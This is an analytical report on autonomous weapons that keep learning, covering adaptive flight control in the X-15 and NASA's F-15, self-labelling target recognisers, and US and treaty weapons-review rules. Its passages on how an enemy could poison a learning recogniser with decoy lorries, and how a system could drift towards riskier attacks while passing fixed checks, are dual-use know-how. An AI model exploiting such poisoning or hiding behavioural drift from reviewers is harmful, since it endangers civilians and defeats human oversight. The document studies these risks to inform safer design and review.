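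However quickly developers retrain the software, they can use only the footage that reaches them, and video from the final seconds of a jammed attack often doesn't. The training data therefore probably contains too few examples of the moments when the software works alone. Developers can partly make up for this with footage from test flights, from a second drone and from attacks in which the link held. Operators also need to know what each update changed, and a significant change may call for a new weapons review.

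### Fewer stray drones or a last chance to abort

Supporters of onboard guidance can argue that it makes attacks less indiscriminate. An explosive drone that loses its link still lands somewhere, and crews will usually send another. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% would cut the number of misses from nearly six per hit to one for every three hits. Even if the true improvement is half as large, far fewer explosives would land in unintended places.

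Some misses are more dangerous than others. An unguided drone that loses its link falls more or less at random, often into a field, while a guided drone that switches to the wrong vehicle steers towards it and may kill everyone inside. Comparing the harm to civilians would require counting these errors separately, and nobody has published the numbers.

The opposing argument is that a person should be able to cancel an attack when the facts change. In the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the law lecturer Elliot Winter notes that the chair of the United Nations talks asked in April 2026 that people be able to deactivate such weapons in a timely manner. Winter favours supervision throughout the attack, with the ability to intervene. Taken literally, his position would forbid a drone from staying locked on its target after jamming cuts its radio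 link.

It would also forbid many older weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and few people think that this alone makes artillery unlawful. But a shell lands near where the gunners aimed it, while a guided drone follows its target. In 12 seconds, a lorry travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 270 metres, which could take it from an empty road into a village. The objection is therefore much stronger for long pursuits of moving vehicles than for a short dive at a bunker.

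A time limit on attacks without a radio link would address much of the concern. Software could continue an attack for a few seconds after the link fails, then abandon it and steer the drone towards open ground, though this would prevent some attacks that would have succeeded. Designers could set a shorter limit near houses and a longer one for a fixed military target. UNN quotes an expert who worries about drones flying 200 kilometres alone, because an error on the way could make them a threat to civilians or friendly troops. A limit of several seconds would prevent such flights while preserving most of the protection against a portable jammer.

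The case for finishing an attack without a link, when nobody can stop it, is weaker for a combat jet than for an FPV drone. An FPV drone carries a live explosive and usually can't find its own way home, so the explosive may fall at random if the drone doesn't finish its attack. Some small drones have other options. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that can return home or fly on through jamming until it recovers satellite navigation. A combat jet can hold its fire, leave the area and attack later once a supervisor has looked again, though its commanders may lose the target.

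## Flight controllers that learn in the air, from the X-15 to NASA's F-15

The attack drones in Ukraine and the AI agents that flew the X-62A gained new skills between flights. Online learning changes an aircraft's behaviour while it is flying. The best public evidence about it comes from flight control, where NASA flew two aircraft that adjusted their own control settings in the air, the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s and a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. Neither aircraft chose targets, but both had a pilot on board who had to work with a controller that kept changing.

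### How the X-15 set its own gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that launched from under the wing of a B-52 bomber and could climb above 350,000 feet. At that height the air is so thin that moving a control surface has almost no effect, but lower down the same movement can make the aircraft turn violently. A controller's gain is how far it moves the surface to correct a given error, for example half a degree of tailplane for every degree per second by which the aircraft is rolling too slowly. A gain that suits thin air is therefore dangerously high in thick air.

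Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third, X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that set its own. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to quiver, which meant that the aircraft was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the quiver below a set size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, express the rule as a comparison:

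$$y = |\text{control signal at the quiver's frequency}| - \text{threshold}$$

The gain fell when $y$ was positive and rose when it was negative. This adaptation is very simple, with one gain for each axis and no lasting memory, and many engineers wouldn't call it learning. But the pilot's controls responded differently depending on what had just happened in the flight, as they would with a learning system.

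The MH-96 usually worked well. During re-entry, it damped out oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controllers did. When NASA altered the X-15's stability in a simulator so much that nobody could fly it unaided, the adaptive controller still made it handle acceptably. But pilots generally didn't notice when electronic parts failed in flight, partly because the gain compensated for the failures. They liked the automatic trimming but were uneasy about losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim that normally confirms that the landing gear has moved.

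The rule could fail because other things could imitate the quiver or hide it. On one flight, electrical noise drove the gain so low that the pilot stopped using the automatic system and steered by hand with the small rockets that controlled the aircraft in thin air. A large stick command could push the electronics to their limits, which hid the quiver and let the gain rise when it should have fallen. NASA describes two flights on which the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the tail surfaces that controlled both.

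### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment's motor starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
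| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which goes too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to direct control of the small rockets |
| 3 min 18 s | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
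| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces rapidly back and forth |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams had warning lights but very little information about what was wrong. His main attitude instrument had two modes. When he took direct control of the rockets, it was in the mode pilots rarely used, but his inputs made sense only for the usual one. He had no reliable backup at that altitude. Barshi and colleagues think he was very likely unable to recognise his control problems.

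People on the ground had better evidence. Their telemetry had become erratic and did not match the radar. One of them reported that Adams seemed to be having trouble with the controls, but the flight controller kept reassuring him. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when it saw the malfunctions.

The adaptive controller therefore did not start the emergency, but it probably made it unsurvivable. After the spin, the controller's gain was too high, and the control surfaces swung from limit to limit as fast as their actuators could move them. Barshi and colleagues blame the resulting loads for the break-up. They say Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to, but he forgot because his workload was extremely high. Once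 the oscillation began, he had 17 seconds to disengage the controller. Orr, Statler and Barshi report in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) that the accelerations incapacitated him, so he may not have been able to reach the switch.

Dydek and colleagues give a different account. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. This reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation, but not the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. They had no flight recordings, and a permanent fault in one surface is a poor match for an electrical disturbance that came and went. Their conclusion that a modern adaptive controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely is too confident, because their simulation replaced the pilot with a simple program that couldn't misread an instrument.

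*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is somewhat reassuring, although few crewed aircraft have ever had such a system.

### The learning rule in NASA's F-15

In early 2006, NASA began testing neural networks that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15. NASA wanted a jet that would stay controllable after damage its designers hadn't planned for.

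The F-15's conventional software calculated how the jet should respond to the stick and moved the control surfaces to match. If the real response differed by more than a set amount, three networks added corrections, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A network's weights are numbers that determine how strongly each input affects its output, and these networks could change theirs 80 times a second. In its basic form, the rule is

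$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} + \text{learning rate} \times \text{error} \times \text{input}$$

Suppose a jammed tailplane halves the jet's response, and the controller multiplies the pilot's command by 1 plus the weight. The weight starts at 0, so a command of 1 produces a response of 0.5 and an error of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.8, the new weight is 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. The response to the same command is then half of 1.4, or 0.7. The error is now 0.3, and the next update raises the weight to 0.64. With repeated updates, the weight approaches 1, which restores the full response.

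| Attempt | Response with a learning rate of 0.8 | Response with a learning rate of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.69 |

In this example, any learning rate above 4 makes the errors grow. At a rate of 5, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and by the third attempt the jet responds in the wrong direction. The controller has to learn fast enough to save a damaged jet without risking the loss of a healthy one.

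NASA's engineers also used a dead zone, a range of small errors that the network doesn't adjust to, which keeps it from constantly responding to noise. With a dead zone of 0.2, learning in the first column would stop at the third attempt, where the error is 0.18, leaving the jet with 82% of its normal response.

### What improved and what got worse

The test team simulated damage with software. In some flights, the software held the left half of the tailplane still to imitate a jam, so pulling the stick produced half the usual pitching force and also rolled the jet. In others, it used the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, to make the jet less stable.

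Learning helped most when the jet was less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives figures for the most severe setting that NASA had flown with learning by then. With learning, the strength of the pitch control could have dropped by about 44% before the jet became unstable, compared with only about 18% without learning.

But the weights did not settle, and they changed again when the pilot repeated one of the test manoeuvres. The jet followed commands more closely afterwards, but it had less protection against fast oscillations. The networks measured how well the jet followed commands, not how close it was to instability, so they would have reacted only once the jet began to oscillate. The F-15's controller could drift towards the edge of instability, which the X-15's controller approached by design.

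The results with the jammed tailplane were mixed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the pitch response and in one case cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But one of the two pilots ran into a roll oscillation in which his corrections fell out of step with the jet's motion and made the oscillation worse. He rated precise roll control at 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where low scores are good. Without learning, he had rated precise flying with the same failures at 3 or 4.

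The cause was a link between roll and pitch that the pitch network had learned. A weight in the roll network could have cancelled the side effect, but it hardly changed because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, even while the pilot was struggling. Engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in a healthy jet.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, identify a deeper fault, which was that one of the network's inputs came from the same error the network was trying to reduce. If the input is simply the error, the learning rule multiplies the error by itself, and because the result is never negative, the weight can only grow. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the network and the flight computer added to the errors. The growing weight caused oscillations, which produced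 more error and made the weight grow faster.

The team removed that input, slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and made unused weights shrink over time. It also gave each axis a single, smaller dead zone. In banking manoeuvres, learning cut the largest roll error from about 14 degrees per second to 7. For precise formation flying with the jammed tailplane, pilots gave average ratings of 4 without learning, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesigned one. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings to draw a firm conclusion. But the first version would have made a real emergency worse for at least one pilot, and engineers needed flight data and a redesign to fix that.

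The pilots were learning too. One pilot gave ratings of 5 and 6 when he first flew with the jam and no help from the networks, but on a later date his ratings for the same failure improved to 3 on both tasks. Practice can evidently give a pilot some of the benefit expected from the software. Bosworth noted an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's, which means each was trying to compensate for the other. A supervisor on the ground would find it much harder to learn how the aircraft handles after a failure.

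### Switching learning off

The F-15's pilots used a cockpit display to choose the simulated failure and which network to use, if any. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) also describes automatic limits. Under the stricter of two settings, the jet went back to its conventional controller if, for example, it rolled faster than 75 degrees per second or flew below 15,000 feet or above 35,000 feet. The control room received a signal when this happened. According to Bosworth, very aggressive pilot inputs caused all the safety disengagements.

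This is a clear improvement on the X-15, where Adams had to remember to disengage the MH-96 in the middle of an emergency, but two problems remain. First, the limits would probably not have caught the roll oscillation, because the roll errors were so small. Second, the conventional controller could safely take over because the F-15 was undamaged. On a jet with a real jam, switching off the learning would remove the correction keeping it under control. The safest fallback for a damaged aircraft may be to hold the weights constant at the last values that worked.

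### When the learner recognises targets

The F-15's sensors measured the jet's actual motion, so the networks got a true error many times a second. A target recogniser has no equivalent measurement. No instrument on the aircraft can detect that the vehicle on camera is really a lorry, so the only labels available in flight may be the system's own.

Suppose a recogniser has to decide between "launcher" and "lorry", and it relies on one input, which is 1 when there are long tubes on the back of the vehicle. It converts its weight $w$ into a confidence with the two-class form of softmax:

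$$\text{confidence in "launcher"} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

The weight starts at 0.40, which gives 60% confidence. The aircraft detects a lorry carrying drainage pipes and labels it a launcher. If the system treats that label as correct, its confidence should have been 100%, so the error is 0.40. A learning rate of 1 then raises the weight to 0.80.

| Lorry with pipes | Weight | Confidence in "launcher" | Error, if the system trusts its own label |
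|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.80 | 69% | 0.31 |
| Third | 1.11 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 1.36 | 80% | 0.20 |

By the sixth lorry, the confidence reaches 85%, enough to trigger an alert if that were the threshold, although the aircraft has not seen a launcher. The recorded error has fallen each time, so an engineer who watched only that number would think the system was improving. A correct label for the first lorry would have made the error −0.60 and lowered the confidence for the second to 45%.

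Designers could let the system train only on labels with very high confidence. This helps only when confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy, and the US Air Force's missile recogniser still reported high confidence while it was failing.

The supervisor's decisions are in some ways a better source of labels, but a pilot who approves a wrong label out of automation bias would train the system to repeat it. The next alert would then arrive with higher confidence and be harder to refuse. Refusals are also ambiguous. A pilot might refuse to attack a real launcher because it is beside a school, and a system trained to treat this as "not a launcher" would get worse at finding launchers. The pilot would have to tell the control station separately whether the label was right and whether the attack was justified, and may not have time to do so.

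### Forgetting, corrupted data and diverging aircraft

Each update reduces the error on what the system is seeing now, but the basic rule doesn't protect what it learned before. A recogniser that spends a week over snow may change the weights it needs for desert, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The F-15 showed a mild version of this within a single flight. Hard turns pushed one of its weights in one direction, and the nose-down manoeuvre that ended them pushed it partway back.

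Bad data can enter by accident, as when electrical noise lowered the X-15's gain, or an enemy can supply it on purpose. An enemy could cheaply mistrain the recogniser in the example above by parking six lorries loaded with pipes along a road. A frozen recogniser might mislabel the same six lorries, but its threshold for the seventh would stay the same. The enemy could also disguise real launchers until the system learned to ignore them.

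Aircraft that start with identical software will also come to differ as they learn. In the F-15 tests, the same jet with the same jam ended up with different weights depending on who was flying it, because each pilot's stick movements were part of the training data. Only one of the two pilots experienced the roll oscillation. A hundred aircraft that learned separately could soon have a hundred versions of the software, and a fault that testers found in one might be absent from another. Sharing every update would keep the fleet identical, but it would also spread one aircraft's errors to all the others.

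As the software learns, a supervisor's experience of it goes out of date. Someone who has learned that the recogniser is poor at overhead views may keep refusing good alerts after it improves. More dangerously, a supervisor may keep trusting software that has become worse at something it used to do well. The MH-96 compensated for failed components, which masked the failures from its pilots, and a learning recogniser's decline could be masked in a similar way if its confidence scores stayed high.

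### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model before the flight | All changes during the mission | The aircraft can't adjust to damage or new conditions |
| Let it learn within fixed bounds | Very large changes | The bounds may block a correction the aircraft needs |
| Learn in the background, and use the result only after a person approves it | Untested changes taking effect | The benefit usually comes too late for the current mission |
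| Restore an earlier version | Lasting damage from bad learning | Somebody or something has to notice the problem first |

Bounds on learning make the most sense for flight control. NASA limited the size of the F-15 controller's weights, and one of them reached its limit, which may have kept the pitch response from recovering fully. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for protection against much larger errors. But the roll oscillation happened with the limits in place, so a controller can still learn badly within them. A runtime guardrail like the X-62A's would also limit what the aircraft does, whatever the weights are.

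It is harder to choose useful bounds for a recogniser. Capping the weight in the lorry example at 1 would hold the confidence at 73%, below the alert threshold. But real recognisers have millions of weights, and tiny changes in many of them can make the system mistake a lorry for a launcher. Limits on performance would be more useful, such as requiring the system to keep passing a stored test of labelled images, though the test would cover only the kinds of scene that somebody thought to include.

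In background learning, the aircraft flies with a frozen model while a copy trains on the same data. Engineers can then compare the two. The supervisor should not approve the updated model in flight, because a pilot can't judge millions of new weights from a message on a screen. If engineers approve it on the ground, the method amounts to offline learning with newer data, much like the rapid retraining of recognition software in Ukraine.

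Restoring an earlier recogniser is easier than restoring an earlier flight controller, because the aircraft can keep flying and hold its fire during the change. The difficulty is knowing when to do it. The aircraft would have to record every update and the data behind it so that engineers could find when the errors began, though this would not undo any attack already made.

The two uses of online learning should therefore be treated differently. A damaged jet may need new control settings within seconds, and its sensors can show whether they work. For a recognition system, the correct answers are seldom available until after the mission, when engineers can retrain it on the ground. Learning during the mission has little advantage except speed, and it lets errors spread before anyone can check them.

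### Learning from a human teacher

The main argument for learning during operations is that armies don't have enough labelled data in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Future Army Applications*, a 2018 survey from the US Army Research Laboratory, Fossaceca and Young say that large labelled datasets are rare in military settings and that access to powerful remote computers will be limited. They want methods that learn stably in the field and perform well after tens to hundreds of examples. One line of work they survey uses human input to help software agents learn faster.

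*Adaptive Online Learning for Human-Robot Teaming in Dynamic Environments* (2019) describes a system that kept learning while it operated simulated vehicles. Its models were trained in interactive simulations with people. They recognised unfamiliar conditions and updated at every time step, using only images from the vehicle's front camera. This let the vehicles anticipate new problems with the terrain or their own mechanics. The approach is promising for driving, where a vehicle that misjudges mud soon gets stuck, which reveals the error. A recognition system may never get such feedback after misidentifying a lorry.

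A teacher would solve that problem, but teaching takes attention. If a system needs 100 labels and each takes ten seconds, the teacher is busy for almost 17 minutes, and a fighter pilot has other work to do in that time. An image analyst on the ground would have more time, but could teach the system only while the link worked. The teacher also has to know the right answer, and some scenes that confuse the software will confuse people too.

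### Civil rules and military use

Civil aviation authorities have been cautious about online learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with the fixed kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covered only models that developers freeze before approval. Regulators certify a particular design, and an aircraft that rewrites its software in flight no longer quite matches the design they examined.

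European law on other products raises the same problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in behaviour that a provider anticipated from those that substantially modify the product, and concludes that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Act leaves most of the regulation of civil aircraft to aviation law and exempts military systems, so it would not stop an air force from using such agents. But traceability is a sensible minimum for a weapon too, because without a record of what an aircraft learned, when, and from which data, nobody can explain its mistakes or tell its supervisor what to watch for.

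The publicly documented military systems learn on the ground, and there is no public evidence that any fielded combat aircraft uses online learning to recognise or select targets. Classified programmes may be experimenting with it.

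## What military rules and the law require, including for weapons that learn

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not forbid an aircraft from learning during a mission. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires testing, training and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials, but it does not specify how much control a supervisor must have over each attack. International law also requires many states to check new weapons before using them, and that duty is hard to meet if the software keeps changing after the check.

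### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Since the judgment can come from commanders as well as operators, an officer who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target before launch might supply all the judgment required. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the large experiment on automation bias in identifying aircraft, was running the Pentagon office in charge of the policy in 2023. He told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

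The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select single objects or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

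| Arrangement | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot picks a vehicle, and the software finishes the attack after the link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software finds a vehicle, and a pilot approves the attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software attacks unless a pilot vetoes it | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |
| The software attacks any launcher it finds in a valley, with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |
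| A supervised battery shoots down missiles in a mass attack on a staffed base | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| A supervised weapon shoots down missiles to protect an unmanned jet | Autonomous, supervised | No |

An aircraft with both an approval mode and a veto mode counts as autonomous, so it needs the review even if its pilots mostly use the approval mode.

Under this scheme, the pilot who approves an attack on the lorry full of drainage pipes has "selected" it, although the software found it, labelled it and displayed it. The scheme is easier to apply than Amoroso and Tamburrini's stricter proposal, but it exempts an arrangement prone to automation bias from the senior review.

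The exemption for defending bases is reasonable because people can't approve shots at a salvo of missiles one by one. It covers only weapons that select equipment, not people, as targets. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and Patriot crews killed three airmen in 2003 after mistaking their aircraft for missiles.

Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unexpected behaviour. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Testers who followed these rules closely would have tried the Air Force's missile recogniser from new angles before anyone relied on it. However, the directive sets no accuracy figure and requires only an acceptable level of unintended attacks.

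Some of the rules for operators address the problems that the Patriot inquiries found. The controls must clearly show which actions are up to the operator and which the system will take, which the director who ordered the launchers to "ready" in April 2003 needed to know. The armed services must certify that operators are trained and make sure they understand the system's limitations. But the directive doesn't specify hours of training, a maximum number of aircraft per supervisor, or a minimum time to decide, so a service could comply on paper by having one pilot supervise five aircraft with thirty seconds to veto an action.

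The system must also complete each attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. An aircraft with a jammed link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. The rule helps when the software can detect that it has reached a limit. It can use a clock to detect that time has run out, but if the aircraft's position is spoofed, it may not detect that the aircraft has left its area. The rule also doesn't prevent an aircraft from destroying the wrong lorry while it is inside both limits.

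### Retesting, waivers and learning

After the first operational tests, engineers must check that any further change has not weakened critical safety features. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the software quickly when they discover unintended behaviour, so it clearly allows for fast offline retraining.

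The directive is much less clear about online learning, because it doesn't say whether each adjustment of a network's weights counts as a change. If it does, nobody could comply when using a system like the one on NASA's F-15, whose networks changed their weights 80 times a second. The Pentagon could instead test the learning rule once and treat the adjustments as normal operation, but the testers would then have approved a process without knowing what it would produce.

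The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't remove the separate requirements for testing and a legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. The directive is also an internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

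CSIS wants the update to cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. A program that assigned targets to twenty jets would then count as an autonomous weapon system. This makes sense, because an error in that program could send all twenty jets to the wrong place. But CSIS would include any AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might cover programs that only sort images for analysts.

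US targeting doctrine has already moved towards veto control. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revision says the speed of future warfare and enemies' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. Directive 3000.09 would allow completely autonomous systems after a senior review.

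Some companies have tried to set stricter limits by contract. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

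### Weapons review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds only the states that have joined it, which include China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and Australia but not the United States, Israel or Turkey. The treaty therefore requires China to review the GJ-11 but does not require Turkey to review the Kızılelma.

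Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the treaty have the same duty under customary law, which binds every state once states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Only a handful of states are known to review their weapons, so the evidence of a general practice is thin. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers who work on military law, write that Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary. But they think states' other commitments imply a similar responsibility, because a state that has promised not to use unlawful weapons can hardly keep that promise without checking whether its weapons are lawful.

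The disagreement has little effect on the United States, which reviewed weapons before the protocol existed and requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. It could matter more for a country outside the treaty that buys autonomous aircraft abroad and has no reviewers of its own.

American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. An unmanned jet with ordinary air-to-air missiles would probably pass these tests easily, but there is doubt about the software that chooses the targets. Reviewers therefore also have to consider targeting rules that they would normally leave to the commander of each attack, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

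Reviewing the software requires a standard for it to meet. For people, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Nobody has agreed how to translate either phrase into an error rate, or whether a machine should meet a higher standard than a person. A single error rate wouldn't be enough, because a larger share of a recogniser's alerts are false where targets are rarer. A useful review would therefore have to approve the software for particular landscapes, sensors and densities of civilian traffic.

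### When the weapon keeps learning

Legal scholars have asked how a state could carry out this duty for a weapon that learns while in use. Testing in advance everything the weapon might learn may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly limited systems. Reviewers would have to predict every event that could change the software, how it would change, and whether the resulting behaviour would be lawful. If just 30 events could each change the software in one of two ways, there would be more than a billion possible combinations.

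Many commentators therefore favour further reviews after the weapon enters service. Reviewers would approve it for a limited set of uses, monitor what it learned and examine it again at intervals. However, the aircraft could learn unlawful behaviour and act on it before the next review, which would then be too late to prevent unlawful use, as Article 36 is meant to do.

Under the scholars' solution, reviewers must approve both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Engineers must then limit the learning so that it can't go beyond what they approved in that time.

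Suppose a system attacks only when the nearest civilians are at least 400 metres away, and reviewers have concluded that 300 metres would also be lawful in the planned conditions. If engineers let learning shorten that distance by at most 5 metres per mission, the system needs another review within 20 missions, or within four if they allow 25 metres. The calculation is this simple only because the lawyers and engineers have agreed on one number to monitor.

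### Learning to aim and learning whom to endanger

The scholars think a system that learns to do its existing task better needs no further legal review if the learning doesn't increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. They call this kind of learning optimisation. They imagine a system whose task is to locate and shoot targets, and which learns to aim ahead of a moving one. If a vehicle travels at 15 metres per second and the shot takes two seconds to arrive, the system has to aim 30 metres ahead.

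If the system learns to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed, the state has to reassess whether it is meeting its legal duty to take all feasible precautions to protect them, even if the system now hits more targets. A system could learn this without anyone intending it. Vehicles are easier to hit in villages because they slow down there, so software rewarded only for hits might learn to wait until its target reaches a village.

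The distinction is sound but harder to apply than it looks, because even learning to aim can change the danger to civilians. Suppose the rules forbid an explosion within 100 metres of civilians, and the vehicle is 120 metres from a crowded bus stop and driving towards it. A shot aimed at the vehicle's current position would miss, so the system has learned to aim 30 metres ahead, which puts the explosion 90 metres from the stop. Although the system has learned nothing about civilians, it will break the rule if its software measures the distance from the vehicle's current position. Measuring from the expected point of impact solves the problem, but someone has to foresee the need for it.

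Checking only for violations of a fixed limit can also miss a gradual change in a system's behaviour. Suppose reviewers expected most attacks to be several hundred metres from civilians. A system that learned to attack at 110 metres every time would obey the 100-metre rule but create much more risk than they had approved. Reviewers would need to monitor the pattern of attacks as well as individual violations.

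### A fleet in which every aircraft learns separately

One review covers 100 aircraft that fly with identical software, but if each aircraft learns from its own missions, reviewers may soon have 100 different weapons to examine. At two days per aircraft, one team would need 200 days to review them all, so monthly reviews would require seven teams and weekly reviews would require 29.

Checking only a sample would save time but would often miss unlawful behavior. Suppose five of the 100 aircraft have learned to attack unlawful targets. If reviewers examine ten aircraft chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that they miss all five.

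The aircraft could report when they had learned enough to need a review, and researchers are working on automated tests for this. Such tests would work well for changes that are easy to measure, such as a new aiming distance. They would be less reliable for a recogniser that trains on its own labels, which could report steady improvement while getting worse, as in the example of the lorries carrying pipes.

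A better option is to review one set of limits that applies to every aircraft. If a separate program keeps them all within an altitude band, how each one learned to fly there doesn't matter much. The look-ahead condition can therefore be met for some kinds of flight control. For target recognition, nobody knows how to set limits on millions of weights so that every version within those limits treats civilians lawfully. The practical way to meet the condition there is offline learning, which means freezing the recogniser during each mission and reviewing the retrained version before the next.

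### Tyres on tanks

Lawyers are still under pressure to work quickly when weapons learn offline. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a military law symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the targeting software stopped recognising them. Engineers had to update the software, and the enemy could then try something else. McKee and Colclough argue that in a war like Ukraine's, such updates may have to arrive in hours rather than weeks or months.

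Tanks are lawful targets with or without tyres, and the update restores the weapon's original ability to recognise them. But it could also expose new groups of civilians to attack, because a recogniser that learns to associate tyres with tanks might start to flag lorries delivering tyres, or tractors parked beside the old tyres that farmers use to weigh down silage covers.

Testing for this depends more on suitable images than on legal expertise. If the new version raised no false alarms on 300 varied images of civilian vehicles with tyres on or around them, engineers could be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on similar scenes was below 1%. The software could process 300 images in minutes, but finding images that show the right landscape from the right height and angle might take much longer. An air force would therefore do well to collect images of difficult civilian scenes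 before it needs them.

Army rules require a new legal review if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. One office at headquarters normally conducts these reviews, and McKee and Colclough consider it a bottleneck. They suggest lawyers in combat units could do a preliminary review and send it to headquarters for final approval. Commanders and lawyers in each theatre of war could also take over some categories of review, with headquarters examining the basic system and theatre staff examining later modifications. A board at headquarters could fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them.

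Having theatre staff review modifications fits the look-ahead condition best, because the first review can define what later updates may change. A unit lawyer would be even faster, but would have little technical help and would work beside commanders who need the weapon back. AI screening is the riskiest part of the plan. A program that sorted cases by the size of the change could mark an update for tyres as routine, because it might involve only a few hundred new images and no new code. McKee and Colclough say the Army should define when retraining for new enemy tactics requires a new review. That definition is probably more urgent than the three reforms, which all depend on it.

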